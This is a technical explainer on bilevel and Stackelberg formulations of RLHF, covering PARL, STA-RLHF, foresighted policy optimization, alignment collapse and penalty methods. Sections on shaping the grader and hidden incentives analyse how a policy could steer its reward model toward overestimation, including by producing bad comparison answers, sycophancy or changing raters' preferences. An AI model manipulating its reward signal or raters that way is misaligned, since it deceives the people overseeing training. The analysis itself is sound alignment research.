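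In their experiment, an agent could eat only by opening a box and then eating immediately. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. Of the 54,000 reward functions searched, the best one rewarded opening a box more than other hungry states, though opening had no value in itself. The agent practised during the first half and could eat efficiently when food arrived. It also learned to run between two boxes, while agents trained with the best reward based only on eating mostly waited beside one.

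Exhaustive search becomes impractical for rewards with many parameters. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis differentiated the designer's objective instead. Their agent chose actions by a softmax rule, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its planned value. The gradient is then the product of the policy's effect on the designer's objective and the reward's effect on the policy. For an agent that does not plan ahead, the second factor has the same form as the derivative of the KL-regularized policy above. They also proved that a flexible enough reward can compensate for an arbitrarily bad model of the environment.

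Slow training is another reason for a reward to differ from the goal, besides limited planning and a KL penalty. Razin and colleagues found that a policy can learn slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model, and saw similar results with a smaller policy and a different ground truth. The threshold theorem does not cover this problem because it assumes that training reaches the best policy. If only very rare responses exceed the threshold, nearly all of the policy's early outputs get a reward of 0, so it has little to learn from.

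*InfAlign* (2024) adjusts rewards for how the model will be used after training. If developers use best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy should be good at producing one excellent answer among many. The method first rescales rewards to between 0 and 1 relative to the reference policy, then transforms them to suit the selection procedure, and runs ordinary RLHF with the transformed rewards.

### One reward for many followers

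Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, extend the leader's problem to followers that act over many steps and differ from one another. The leader chooses a configuration $x$, which may affect rewards or the workings of the environment. Chance then supplies a context $\xi$, such as a follower's own preferences, and the follower optimizes its policy:

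$$\min_x\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[f(x,\pi^*_{x,\xi},\xi)\big]\qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi^*_{x,\xi}=\arg\max_{\pi}J_{\lambda,x,\xi}(\pi)$$

Here $f$ is the leader's loss, and $J_\lambda$ is the follower's reward plus $\lambda$ times the randomness of its policy. PARL's version of RLHF is a special case in which $f$ is the prediction loss and the context does not vary. In another case, closer to the game of Wang and colleagues, a principal adds a bonus to agents' existing rewards to serve its own objective.

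The randomness term makes the best response unique and gives it a softmax form. Its derivative therefore needs no Hessian:

$$\frac{d\pi^*(a\mid s)}{dx}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\pi^*(a\mid s)\,\partial_x A(s,a)$$

The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much the long-run value of action $a$ in situation $s$ exceeds the policy's average there. If the task lasts one step and $x$ is the reward for one response, this reduces to the derivative used for the threshold theorem, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The leader can estimate it from the followers' behaviour without knowing how they learned.

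In one test, followers crossed a grid of four rooms to reach one of two goals. The leader wanted them to pass through a marked cell and could penalize other routes, though doing so reduced its own reward. The shortest path to one goal already led through the right room, but the leader had to block the shortest path to the other. In one setting, the method of Thoma and colleagues found penalties that redirected both kinds of follower and scored 0.91, while two other methods redirected only one kind and scored 0.58 and 0.59. Across nine settings, it clearly led in two, while a method that computed the exact gradient from full knowledge of the environment scored higher in five.

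In a second test, the method set an income tax and a separate sales tax on each of three goods for two groups of households with different tastes. It raised simulated social welfare by about 25% and taxed the goods households liked most at a lower rate than those they liked least.

The same difficulty arises when several developers train on one public reward model. Wang and colleagues compute a new threshold for each prompt and reference policy, which a fixed reward model cannot do. Suppose three answers have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, with $\beta=1$ and $B=2$. For a weak model that gives them with probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01, it is best to assign a reward of 2 to both of the better answers and 0 to the worst. A stronger model, with probabilities 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40, would reach an average utility of 1.82 if only the best answer received the reward of 2. It reaches 1.41 when trained on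 the weak model's reward, and would reach 1.65 with the honest reward, which equals each answer's utility.

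## What if the policy moves first and the reward model responds?

PARL and the threshold reward of Wang and colleagues both make the reward model the leader. In 2024 Makar-Limanov, Prakash and colleagues reversed the order with STA-RLHF, short for "Stackelberg aligned reinforcement learning with human feedback". The policy commits first, and developers then fit the reward model to people's judgements of the policy's outputs. The policy is therefore trained to score well under the next reward model instead of the current one.

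### Which order matches real training

STA-RLHF searches for a Stackelberg equilibrium by what Cai and colleagues call nested optimization. In general, a nested method puts the follower's training inside the leader's:

1. Draw outputs from the current policy and collect labels for them.
2. In an inner loop, update the reward model many times, until it is close to its best fit.
3. In the outer loop, move the policy one step, then return to the first step.

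The inner loop keeps the reward model up to date, but that alone doesn't make the policy's update account for how the reward model will change after the next step. Gauthier and colleagues describe STA-RLHF's nested gradients as heuristic and note that Makar-Limanov and colleagues did not work out this change analytically.

*Bi-Level Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (2025), by some of the same researchers, applies this idea to actor-critic methods, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. Naicheng He, a co-author, describes one of the proposed changes as nesting the critic's updates so that the critic learns a best response.

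The right order for a training run treats as the follower whichever model finishes adjusting before the other changes again. If labels arrive continuously and developers refit the reward model almost fully between small policy updates, the policy leads. If a company publishes a fixed reward model and other developers train policies on it to completion, the reward model leads. The reward model also leads in the sequential pipeline. Developers don't refit it after training the policy, so the policy's training has no influence on it to account for.

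Iterated RLHF with a few long rounds doesn't fit either order well, because developers alternate between the two models and train each nearly to convergence. No reward model is trained after the last round, so a policy-first analysis describes the earlier rounds better than the last one, which produces the released model.

### Splitting the policy's gradient

Let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the reward model that best fits judgements of the policy's outputs. The policy maximizes $F(\theta)=J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, and the chain rule splits the gradient:

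$$\nabla F(\theta)=\underbrace{\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\phi^*)}_{\text{usual policy gradient}}\;+\;\underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J(\theta,\phi^*)}_{\text{steering term}}$$

PPO and similar algorithms follow only the first part. The steering term corresponds to the passengers who stay away in the ferry example.

One factor of the steering term is $\nabla_\phi J$. Because the KL penalty does not depend on the reward model, this factor is the average gradient of the score over the policy's own outputs, $\bar g=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)]$. A small change to the reward model in this direction would raise the policy's average score fastest.

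The other factor, $d\phi^*/d\theta$, comes from the implicit function theorem, as in PARL but with the roles exchanged:

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\mathcal{L},\qquad H=\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}\mathcal{L}$$

The matrix to invert now belongs to the reward model's loss. Gauthier and colleagues make this expression easier to interpret with influence functions, which statisticians use to calculate how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more. Let $\ell(y;\phi)$ be the loss on one response. Adding a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ to that response moves the best fit at the rate

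$$\mathcal{I}(y)=\frac{d\phi^*_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\phi\ell(y;\phi^*)$$

The vector $-\nabla_\phi\ell$ gives the direction and strength with which that response pushes the parameters. Multiplying it by $H^{-1}$ gives the resulting change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss is flatter.

Changing the policy changes how often each response appears in the training data, which amounts to reweighting data points. The log-derivative trick turns this into an average:

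$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\mathcal{I}(y)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big)^{\!\top}\Big]$$

Both parts of $\nabla F$ are now averages of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, so they combine into an ordinary policy gradient with a different reward. Gauthier and colleagues call it the implicit effective reward:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r_{\phi^*}(x,y)+\big\langle\bar g,\;\mathcal{I}(y)\big\rangle$$

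The added inner product measures how much the policy's average score would rise after the refit if $y$ appeared more often in the training data. With comparisons instead of individual ratings, the only change is that the formula averages the influence over the other response in each pair, which Gauthier and colleagues draw from the reference policy.

### When the steering term corrects errors

Suppose people rate each response at its true utility $U(y)$, and the reward model minimizes the squared error $\tfrac12(r_\phi(y)-U(y))^2$. Substituting this loss into the effective reward gives

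$$\tilde r(y)=r(y)-\kappa(y)\,\big(r(y)-U(y)\big),\qquad \kappa(y)=\bar g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\phi r(y)$$

The factor $\kappa(y)$ measures how much of a correction to the score of $y$ carries over to the policy's average score. When $\kappa(y)$ is positive, the policy loses reward for overrated responses, because labels will soon lower their scores, and gains reward for underrated ones. Gauthier and colleagues therefore describe an optimal policy as "naturally self-correcting".

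The correction is exact in one common case, where the reward model adds a constant $c$ to every score and the regularization does not restrict $c$. Since $\partial r/\partial c=1$ everywhere, the column of $H$ for $c$ equals $\bar g$. $H^{-1}\bar g$ is therefore the unit vector for $c$, so $\kappa(y)=1$ and $\tilde r(y)=U(y)$ for every response. The policy then trains as if on true utility, even if the reward model is far too simple to represent that utility.

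The best choice of $c$ makes the average score on the policy's outputs equal their average rating. A policy can then score well after the refit only if its outputs are rated well.

### Alignment collapse

Without the steering term, training can lead to what Gauthier and colleagues call "alignment collapse". They write the score as true utility plus an error, $r=U+\epsilon$. The usual policy gradient doesn't separate the two, so it raises both, and the policy drifts towards outputs that the reward model overrates. Labels on these new outputs may correct the error there, but by then the policy has moved, and the next update can take it to another region where the reward model is unreliable.

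Their abstract makes the stronger claim that feedback on such outputs reinforces the errors. Accurate labels on an overrated output would normally lower its score, so reinforcement needs a further explanation, which their linear example supplies. The output is a vector $y$, the score is $w^\top y$, and a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|y\|^2$ replaces the usual KL penalty on the policy. The policy's best output is then $y=w/\beta$, which points in the same direction as $w$. A gradient step on the reward model's squared error moves $w$ along $y$, and therefore along $w$ itself, so retraining can change the length of $w$ but not its direction.

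The process settles where the score and the true utility nearly agree. Without weight decay (a pull of the parameters towards zero), they agree exactly. The reward model has no error on the outputs it receives, and nothing corrects its wrong predictions on other outputs, so the outcome is performatively stable but not optimal.

Their simulation uses 50 dimensions, of which people care about three. True utility peaks at 10. The initial weights are 1 on the three relevant dimensions and 0 on the others, with small random noise added to all 50. For a typical draw of the noise, the formula gives a final utility of about 3.9. The best output in the starting direction would reach 6.0, but the policy overshoots it.

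The linear analysis also assumes that the policy gives a single output each round. If outputs varied a little in every direction, enough fresh labels would turn $w$ towards the slope of true utility. The collapse in this example therefore comes partly from too little exploration, which developers could fix without anticipating anything.

### Three versions of the correction

Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimization (FPO), which adds a correction with weight $\gamma$ to the reward to restore the missing term. The exact correction, $\langle\bar g,\mathcal{I}(y)\rangle$, requires the labels that new outputs would receive and the inverse Hessian of the reward model's loss, which is impractical to compute for a large model.

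The relaxed form replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, uses the score gradient of the response itself instead of the average $\bar g$, and evaluates both at the reward model's current parameters. For squared error it becomes

$$\tilde{\mathcal{R}}(y)=-\big(r_\phi(y)-U(y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)\big\|^2$$

This squared norm is proportional to how much one training step on $y$ would change the score of $y$ itself. It matches TracIn, an existing method for tracing predictions back to training examples. The squared norm is never negative, so the relaxed form always penalizes overrated responses and favours underrated ones.

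But it needs $U$, and with $U$ in the formula the policy receives true utility directly. In the 50-dimensional simulation, $\gamma=0.1$ and the ideal output has a squared length of 12. Near that output, the score and its correction add up to

$$r-1.2\,(r-U)=1.2\,U-0.2\,r$$

The policy is then optimizing almost entirely for true utility, with a small negative weight on the reward model, so it ends close to the ideal output, as expected.

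The lookahead form does without $U$. A training step on $y$ changes its score by roughly the learning rate times $\tilde{\mathcal{R}}(y)$, so Gauthier and colleagues estimate the correction from the latest change in the reward model:

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}(y)=r_{\phi_t}(y)-r_{\phi_{t-1}}(y)$$

Adding $\gamma\hat{\mathcal{R}}$ to the current score extrapolates the reward model's recent trend, so if the last update lowered a response's score, the correction lowers it further. The approximation is exact only to first order, and only if the last update trained on $y$ itself. In practice, that update trained on other responses.

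With comparisons, the error $r-U$ gives way to the reward model's overconfidence $\delta$, its predicted chance that $y$ beats the other response $y'$ minus the true chance. The relaxed correction becomes

$$\tilde{\mathcal{R}}(y,y')=-\,\delta\;\big\langle\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y),\;\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)-\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y')\big\rangle$$

The lookahead form estimates $\delta$ by dividing the change in the score gap between the two responses by the squared length of that gap's gradient.

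### The ten-dimensional test

A second simulation replaces the linear reward model with a neural network that has two hidden layers of 32 units each. Outputs have ten dimensions, and true utility again has a single peak of height 10. The policy explores by adding random noise to its output. In each of 4,000 rounds, the policy takes 15 gradient steps, then the reward model receives five new rated outputs and trains on the latest 50.

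Under standard iterated RLHF, the policy moved towards the peak and then drifted away. With the relaxed correction, which again used true utility, the policy converged to the peak. The pattern held across five random seeds.

Gauthier and colleagues then varied the standard method to find out when it collapses. Widening the hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely removed the problem. Training on the latest 500 outputs instead of the latest one did not help consistently, but keeping every output since the start let the standard method approach the peak. Collapse was thus more likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true utility. This is consistent with the effective reward, because if the reward model fits $U$ exactly on the policy's outputs, the error $r-U$ is zero and so is the steering term. In practice, a larger reward model and a full record of old labels are easier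 to provide than an estimate of influence, and neither requires true utility at every output the policy considers.

Gauthier and colleagues used the same simulation to test the derivation's assumption that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which guarantees a unique best fit. They computed the Hessian at 81 points during training and found a negative eigenvalue every time, the lowest being −10.2. At each of these points the loss curved downwards in some direction, so the parameters were not at a strict minimum and the influence formula did not strictly apply.

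They also compared the policy gradient from the full correction with the one that replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, which avoids inverting the Hessian. The two usually pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 would mean identical directions). This doesn't show that either version gives the true derivative of the best fit, and that derivative may not exist when the loss has several minima.

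### The language-model test

For a more realistic test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. A frozen copy of the same model, the "oracle", took the place of people. At each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight responses of at most 32 tokens to a single prompt, and the method chose one. The policy then trained to make the chosen response more likely, while the reward model trained on the oracle's comparison of that response with one of the oracle's own.

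Standard iterated RLHF chose the response with the highest reward-model score, and the two FPO variants added their corrections to this score. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then judged the trained models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The judge was not told which model wrote which answer.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided cases won |
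|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first result is far too large to be chance variation across questions, but the methods used different amounts of information. The relaxed correction uses the oracle's verdict on all eight candidates, about 4,000 verdicts over the run, while the standard method uses 500. Gauthier and colleagues do not report a run that simply picks the candidate the oracle rates highest, so the gain could come from the extra verdicts instead of the foresight.

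The oracle's utility is highest for text to which the frozen Llama model assigns high probability, and the policy started as that same model. Favouring such text keeps the policy near its starting point, much as a KL penalty would. The published comparisons leave out the policy before training, so they don't show whether relaxed FPO improved the answers or damaged them less than the standard method did.

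Relaxed FPO may win some comparisons because it is cautious. The judge is instructed to penalize confident falsehoods, and in five of Gauthier and colleagues' ten printed examples, relaxed FPO declines to answer or says it has no information. One of these examples is a question about the name of the United Arab Emirates, which both other models answer.

Lookahead FPO is the fairer comparison because it selects responses without using the oracle. Its lead of 242 to 201 has a one-sided p-value of 0.029. If the two models were equally good, a lead at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. A two-sided test, which also allows for the method being worse, gives about 0.06. On the 59 questions classed as adversarial, the count was 21 to 17, which could easily be chance. Each method was trained only once, and these p-values don't account for variation between training runs.

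In about 93% of cases, the lookahead estimate correctly identified whether the reward model was overconfident or underconfident. It changed which response the method chose in 45% of steps. Neither variant reduced general knowledge, as all three models answered close to 49% of the MMLU exam questions correctly.

The reward model in this test was also unusually easy to anticipate. Gauthier and colleagues froze almost all of it and trained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a score. With fixed features the loss is convex, so the derivation's assumption comes much closer to holding than it would for a fully trained reward model. The training ran on a laptop and the judging on a remote service, and the whole experiment took about ten hours.

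### A motive to shape the grader

Gauthier and colleagues argue that a policy corrects itself when it anticipates the refit. They also explain sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, as the best strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model towards overestimation. Both claims follow from the effective reward, which favours any response that will raise later scores by being in the training data. Whether such responses are good depends on how the reward model learns.

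Suppose a policy can give a good short answer, a bad short answer or a long answer, which people value at 2, −2 and 1. The reward model is so simple that it can only distinguish long answers from short ones. Labels are unlimited and accurate, and $\beta=1$. With ratings, the reward model fits one score for short answers and another for long ones. With comparisons, both answers in a pair come from the policy, short answers score 0, and long answers score $w$, with a small penalty of $0.005\,w^2$ to give the fit a unique minimum. The table shows where training settles, or the policy's best choice if it anticipates the refit:

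| Feedback | Anticipates the refit | Good short | Bad short | Long | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | – | 60% | 10% | 30% | 1.30 |
| Ratings | No | 67% | 11% | 22% | 1.34 |
| Ratings | Yes | 84% | 0.3% | 15% | 1.83 |
| Comparisons | No | 68% | 11% | 21% | 1.34 |
| Comparisons | Yes | 0% | 19% | 81% | 0.44 |

When the feedback consists of ratings, the effective reward equals true utility, and anticipation works as Gauthier and colleagues intend. The reward model gives good and bad short answers the same score, but a policy that anticipates the refit still learns to avoid the bad ones, because their low ratings would reduce its later scores.

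When the reward model is trained on comparisons, the policy stops giving good short answers, because they would beat the long ones and lower $w$, but keeps giving bad short answers for the long ones to beat. This raises $w$ from −0.48 to 2.05 and the policy's average score from −0.10 to 1.66, while true utility falls sharply. Every label is correct, and the reward model fits the comparisons it receives almost as well as the small penalty allows.

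Comparisons measure only differences in value, so a policy can make one answer look better by producing a worse one to compare it with. Gauthier and colleagues draw the second answer from the reference policy, so the policy being trained controls only one answer in each comparison. In the example, true utility is then 1.15 with anticipation, which is still lower than without it.

The relaxed correction does not reward this trick, because it counts only how training on a response changes that response's own score, and a bad short answer always scores 0 here. The approximation therefore removes a harmful part of the exact steering term along with the computationally demanding matrix, so a more faithful estimate of influence could make the policy worse.

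### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied incentives of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, before anyone wrote RLHF as a Stackelberg game. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. In their main example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

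An incentive is present, in their terms, if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner would find that behaviour given unlimited capacity and training, and hidden otherwise. The learner may still not pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because it has too little data. In standard iterated RLHF, the incentive to shape the reward model is present but largely hidden, because each policy update treats the reward model as fixed. Adding the steering term reveals this incentive.

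Krueger and colleagues built small tests to find what else can reveal an incentive. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict at the next step. Learners trained with ordinary gradient methods did not exploit this. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that periodically replaces the worst learners with copies of the best. The loss function stayed the same, but learners could now come to exploit the opportunity at high rates, because the outer loop selected for results over many steps.

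In a second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self and is meant to maximize only its immediate reward. Some algorithms still learned to cooperate with their future selves, so setting the discount factor to zero does not always make a learner short-sighted. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

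The same could happen in iterated RLHF without FPO. A developer might train several policies, refitting each one's reward model over several rounds, and keep the policy with the highest final score. This selection is an outer loop over the refits, and it favours policies that happened to shape their reward models in ways that raised their scores, even though no update contained a steering term. Selecting on fresh human judgements of the outputs instead would remove the advantage of having a generous reward model, but policies that flatter the judges would still have an advantage.

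Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping, which rotates learners among several copies of the environment so that none benefits from its earlier influence. It worked in the small tests but not in the recommender. The analogue in RLHF would score each policy with a reward model fitted to other policies' outputs. This would weaken the incentive to shape the reward model, but it would also bring back the distribution mismatch that refitting is meant to fix.

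### Which effect wins

How much the steering term matters depends on the reward model's errors and on the policy's share of the data. If new outputs make up a tenth of a pooled dataset, they have roughly a tenth of the influence on the fit that they would have alone. Keeping old labels therefore weakens both the correction and the policy's incentive to shape the reward model.

When influence is substantial, the correction dominates if a higher average score after the refit requires higher true utility. Accurate ratings and a free constant guarantee this. Comparisons with a fixed set of well-understood answers come closer to meeting this condition than comparisons among the policy's own outputs. The shaping motive dominates when some outputs can raise the scores of others, as the bad short answers do. This is easier when the reward model has too little capacity, because it has to treat very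 different responses alike. Gauthier and colleagues also found collapse most likely when capacity is low, so the steering term is strongest when its direction is least certain.

Errors in the labels are a separate problem, which refitting the reward model cannot fix. With ratings and a free constant, the effective reward equals whatever people report. If flattery raises an answer's rating one point above what the answer is worth, the effective reward includes that point. A policy that anticipates several rounds would also gain from changing what people like. Krueger and colleagues raised this possibility for any training on human feedback, because changing people's preferences can make them easier to satisfy.

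A policy's influence on the reward model's training data can also help improve the reward model. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) train policies to find comparisons that a preference model may get backwards, so that people can label them. Human preferences are not available during this search, so the policies look for pairs on which several preference models disagree. Experiments with a synthetic judge support using disagreement as a sign of likely error. The policies are trained adversarially, with one trying to increase disagreement and another trying to reduce it. Neither is rewarded for scoring higher under the next reward model, so neither has a reason to use its influence on the training data to inflate its own scores.

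## How are bilevel problems solved, and what is guaranteed?

The hypergradient formulas so far hold only at the follower's best response, which training rarely reaches. Most of them also contain an inverse Hessian that is impractical to compute for a large network. Practical algorithms therefore train the follower for a limited number of steps and approximate the term for its reaction to the leader. Most of the theory covers the case where the reward model leads. Let $F(\phi,\theta)$ be the leader's loss when the policy has parameters $\theta$. PARL's objective is $F(\phi)=F(\phi,\theta^*(\phi))$.

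### Implicit differentiation

A-PARL, the algorithm that Chakraborty and colleagues designed for PARL, updates the policy $K$ times for each change to the reward model. With the reward parameters fixed at $\phi_t$, it repeats

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha_\theta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\phi_t)$$

It then treats the resulting policy $\theta_K$ as the best response and updates the reward model once:

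$$\phi_{t+1}=\phi_t-\alpha_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\theta_K}}\Big[\nabla_\phi\ell_\phi(z)+\ell_\phi(z)\,M^{\top}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{h}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_K}(a^i_h\mid s^i_h)\Big],\qquad M=-\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J\big]^{-1}\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}J$$

The matrix $M$ is the earlier formula for $d\theta^*/d\phi$, evaluated at $\theta_K$. Under their assumptions, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that after $T$ reward updates

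$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big\|\nabla F(\phi_t)\big\|^2\le\frac{C}{T}$$

for some constant $C$. In the proof, the number of policy updates grows by one with each reward update. The theorem also assumes that the algorithm knows every expectation in the update exactly. Real training has only samples, and the inverse of a noisy matrix is a biased estimate of the true inverse even when the noise averages to zero.

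*Bi-Level Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, the work on actor-critic methods mentioned earlier, makes the inversion cheaper. A Nyström approximation computes only $k$ columns of the Hessian and reconstructs the rest from them:

$$H\approx H_{:,S}\,\big[H_{S,S}\big]^{-1}H_{S,:}$$

Here $S$ is the set of chosen columns. After adding a small multiple of the identity matrix, the algorithm needs to invert only a $k\times k$ matrix. This works well if a few directions account for most of the curvature.

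### How strong is PARL's curvature condition?

Shen and colleagues write that PARL requires the follower's objective to be strongly convex, which is false for the return of a reinforcement learning policy. The April 2024 version of the PARL paper does not state that requirement. Chakraborty and colleagues call the return non-convex and assume the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition instead:

$$\tfrac12\big\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\phi)\big\|^2\ge\mu\,\big(\max_{\theta'}J(\theta',\phi)-J(\theta,\phi)\big)$$

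This assumption allows the objective to curve upward or downward, but its gradient can be zero only at the best policy. They also assume that the best policy is unique and that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least some fixed positive constant in absolute value.

Together, these conditions are much the same as strong convexity. With the sign reversed so that the follower minimizes, all eigenvalues are positive at the best policy. They change continuously with $\theta$, so none can turn negative without passing through the interval around zero that the conditions exclude. If the eigenvalue condition holds throughout a convex region around the best policy, the follower's loss is strongly convex there. Shen and colleagues are therefore right about what the assumption implies, but they misdescribe what the paper states.

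The condition also cannot hold for all parameter values. Under PL, the return must fall at least in proportion to the squared distance from the best policy, but Chakraborty and colleagues also assume bounded rewards, so the return cannot fall indefinitely. They give a softmax policy, which turns a number for each action into probabilities, as an example that meets the condition. In the simplest softmax policy, which has a separate number for every action in every situation, adding a constant to all the numbers in one situation doesn't change the policy, so the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero. The proof inverts the Hessian only at the best policy and at the policy that training reaches, so a weaker, local condition might be enough.

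### A missing term in the Hessian

The formula for the Hessian in the same version of the paper is incomplete. Let $S_h$ be the sum of the gradients $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ for all actions up to step $h$. The policy gradient is $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_h\gamma^h r_h S_h\big]$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. A second differentiation has to account for $\theta$ twice, because it affects both $S_h$ and the probability of each trajectory:

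$$\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h\gamma^h r_h\big(S_hS_h^{\top}+\nabla_\theta S_h\big)\Big]$$

Chakraborty and colleagues have only the $\nabla_\theta S_h$ part, in the main text and in the proofs. The outer product $S_hS_h^\top$ is missing.

The omission matters even in a small problem. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with rewards 1 and 0 and picks the first with probability $\sigma(\theta)$. At $\theta=0$ the curvature of the return is zero, but the incomplete formula gives −0.125. Adding 1 to both rewards changes the formula's result to −0.375, and subtracting 1 changes it to +0.125, while the true curvature remains zero. Comparisons do not fix a zero point for the reward, so even the sign of the formula's result is arbitrary.

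The convergence theorem probably still holds. Its assumptions already bound the missing term, so restoring that term should change the constant $C$ but not the rate. The experiments used first-order approximations, so the error may not have affected them. But implementing the formula as printed will give wrong hypergradients.

### Penalty methods

Penalty methods avoid differentiating the best response. They let the leader choose both sets of parameters, but charge it for any policy that is not optimal for the follower:

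$$\min_{\phi,\theta}\;F(\phi,\theta)+\lambda\,p(\phi,\theta)$$

The penalty $p$ is zero when the policy is a best response and positive otherwise, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Gradient descent on this sum updates both models:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\alpha\big(\nabla_\phi F+\lambda\nabla_\phi p\big),\qquad\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\big(\nabla_\theta F+\lambda\nabla_\theta p\big)$$

Shen and colleagues propose two penalties. The value penalty is the return that the policy falls short by:

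$$p_{\text{value}}(\phi,\theta)=\max_{\theta'}J(\theta',\phi)-J(\theta,\phi)$$

Its gradient with respect to $\phi$ needs no second derivatives. At the maximum, small changes in $\theta'$ have no first-order effect on $J$, so the derivative of the first term is $\nabla_\phi J$ evaluated at the best policy. An inner loop of policy training approximates that policy.

The Bellman penalty looks at each decision separately. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and let $\mathcal{H}$ be the entropy, or randomness, of a choice, which the follower's objective rewards with weight $\beta$. Then

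$$p_{\text{Bellman}}(\phi,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\pi}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}Q^*(s,a)+\beta\mathcal{H}(\pi)\big\}-\big\{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}Q^*(s,a)+\beta\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)\big\}\Big]$$

The two penalties are identical when a language model's whole response counts as one action and the KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus. Both equal $\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*_\phi)$, which follows from the derivation of the closed-form optimal policy.

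The ferry example shows the effect of the penalty weight. The penalty is $\tfrac12(q-(10-p))^2$, the benefit that passengers lose if they make $q$ thousand crossings instead of the number they would choose. The last column gives the condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the penalized problem. The number of steps gradient descent needs is roughly proportional to this ratio.

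| Penalty weight | Fare | Crossings assumed | Crossings passengers make | Actual profit | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.33 | 5.33 | 2.67 | 14.22 | 3 |
| 10 | 6.21 | 4.21 | 3.79 | 15.96 | 19 |
| 100 | 6.02 | 4.02 | 3.98 | 16.00 | 199 |
| Exact solution | 6.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 | – |

With a small weight, the company plans for passengers who buy more than they want to. The error always makes the leader's result look better than it is, because the penalized problem lets the leader shift the follower's choice in its own favour. A large weight removes this bias but makes the problem harder to solve. To bring the follower's shortfall below $\delta$, Shen and colleagues need a weight of order $1/\delta$ with the value penalty and $1/\sqrt\delta$ with the Bellman penalty. The number of iterations grows in proportion to the weight. They prove that approximate solutions of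 the penalized problem are also approximate solutions of the bilevel problem, without assuming that the return is convex.

Their results cover problems with finitely many situations and actions. Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to continuous ones and count the samples. Their algorithm trains two policies for each reward model. The first, $\theta$, maximizes the return, while the second, $\theta'$, also leans towards whatever lowers the leader's loss:

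$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta,\phi),\qquad\theta'\leftarrow\theta'+\alpha'\Big(\nabla_\theta J(\theta',\phi)-\tfrac1\lambda\nabla_\theta F(\phi,\theta')\Big)$$

(They also scale each of these steps to a fixed length.) After $K$ such updates, the reward model takes one step:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\Big[\nabla_\phi F(\phi,\theta')+\lambda\big(\nabla_\phi J(\theta,\phi)-\nabla_\phi J(\theta',\phi)\big)\Big]$$

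The inner brackets contain the difference between the average reward gradients on the two policies' outputs. This difference, multiplied by $\lambda$, replaces the response term. Gaur and colleagues correctly add this product in their derivation, but their pseudocode subtracts it.

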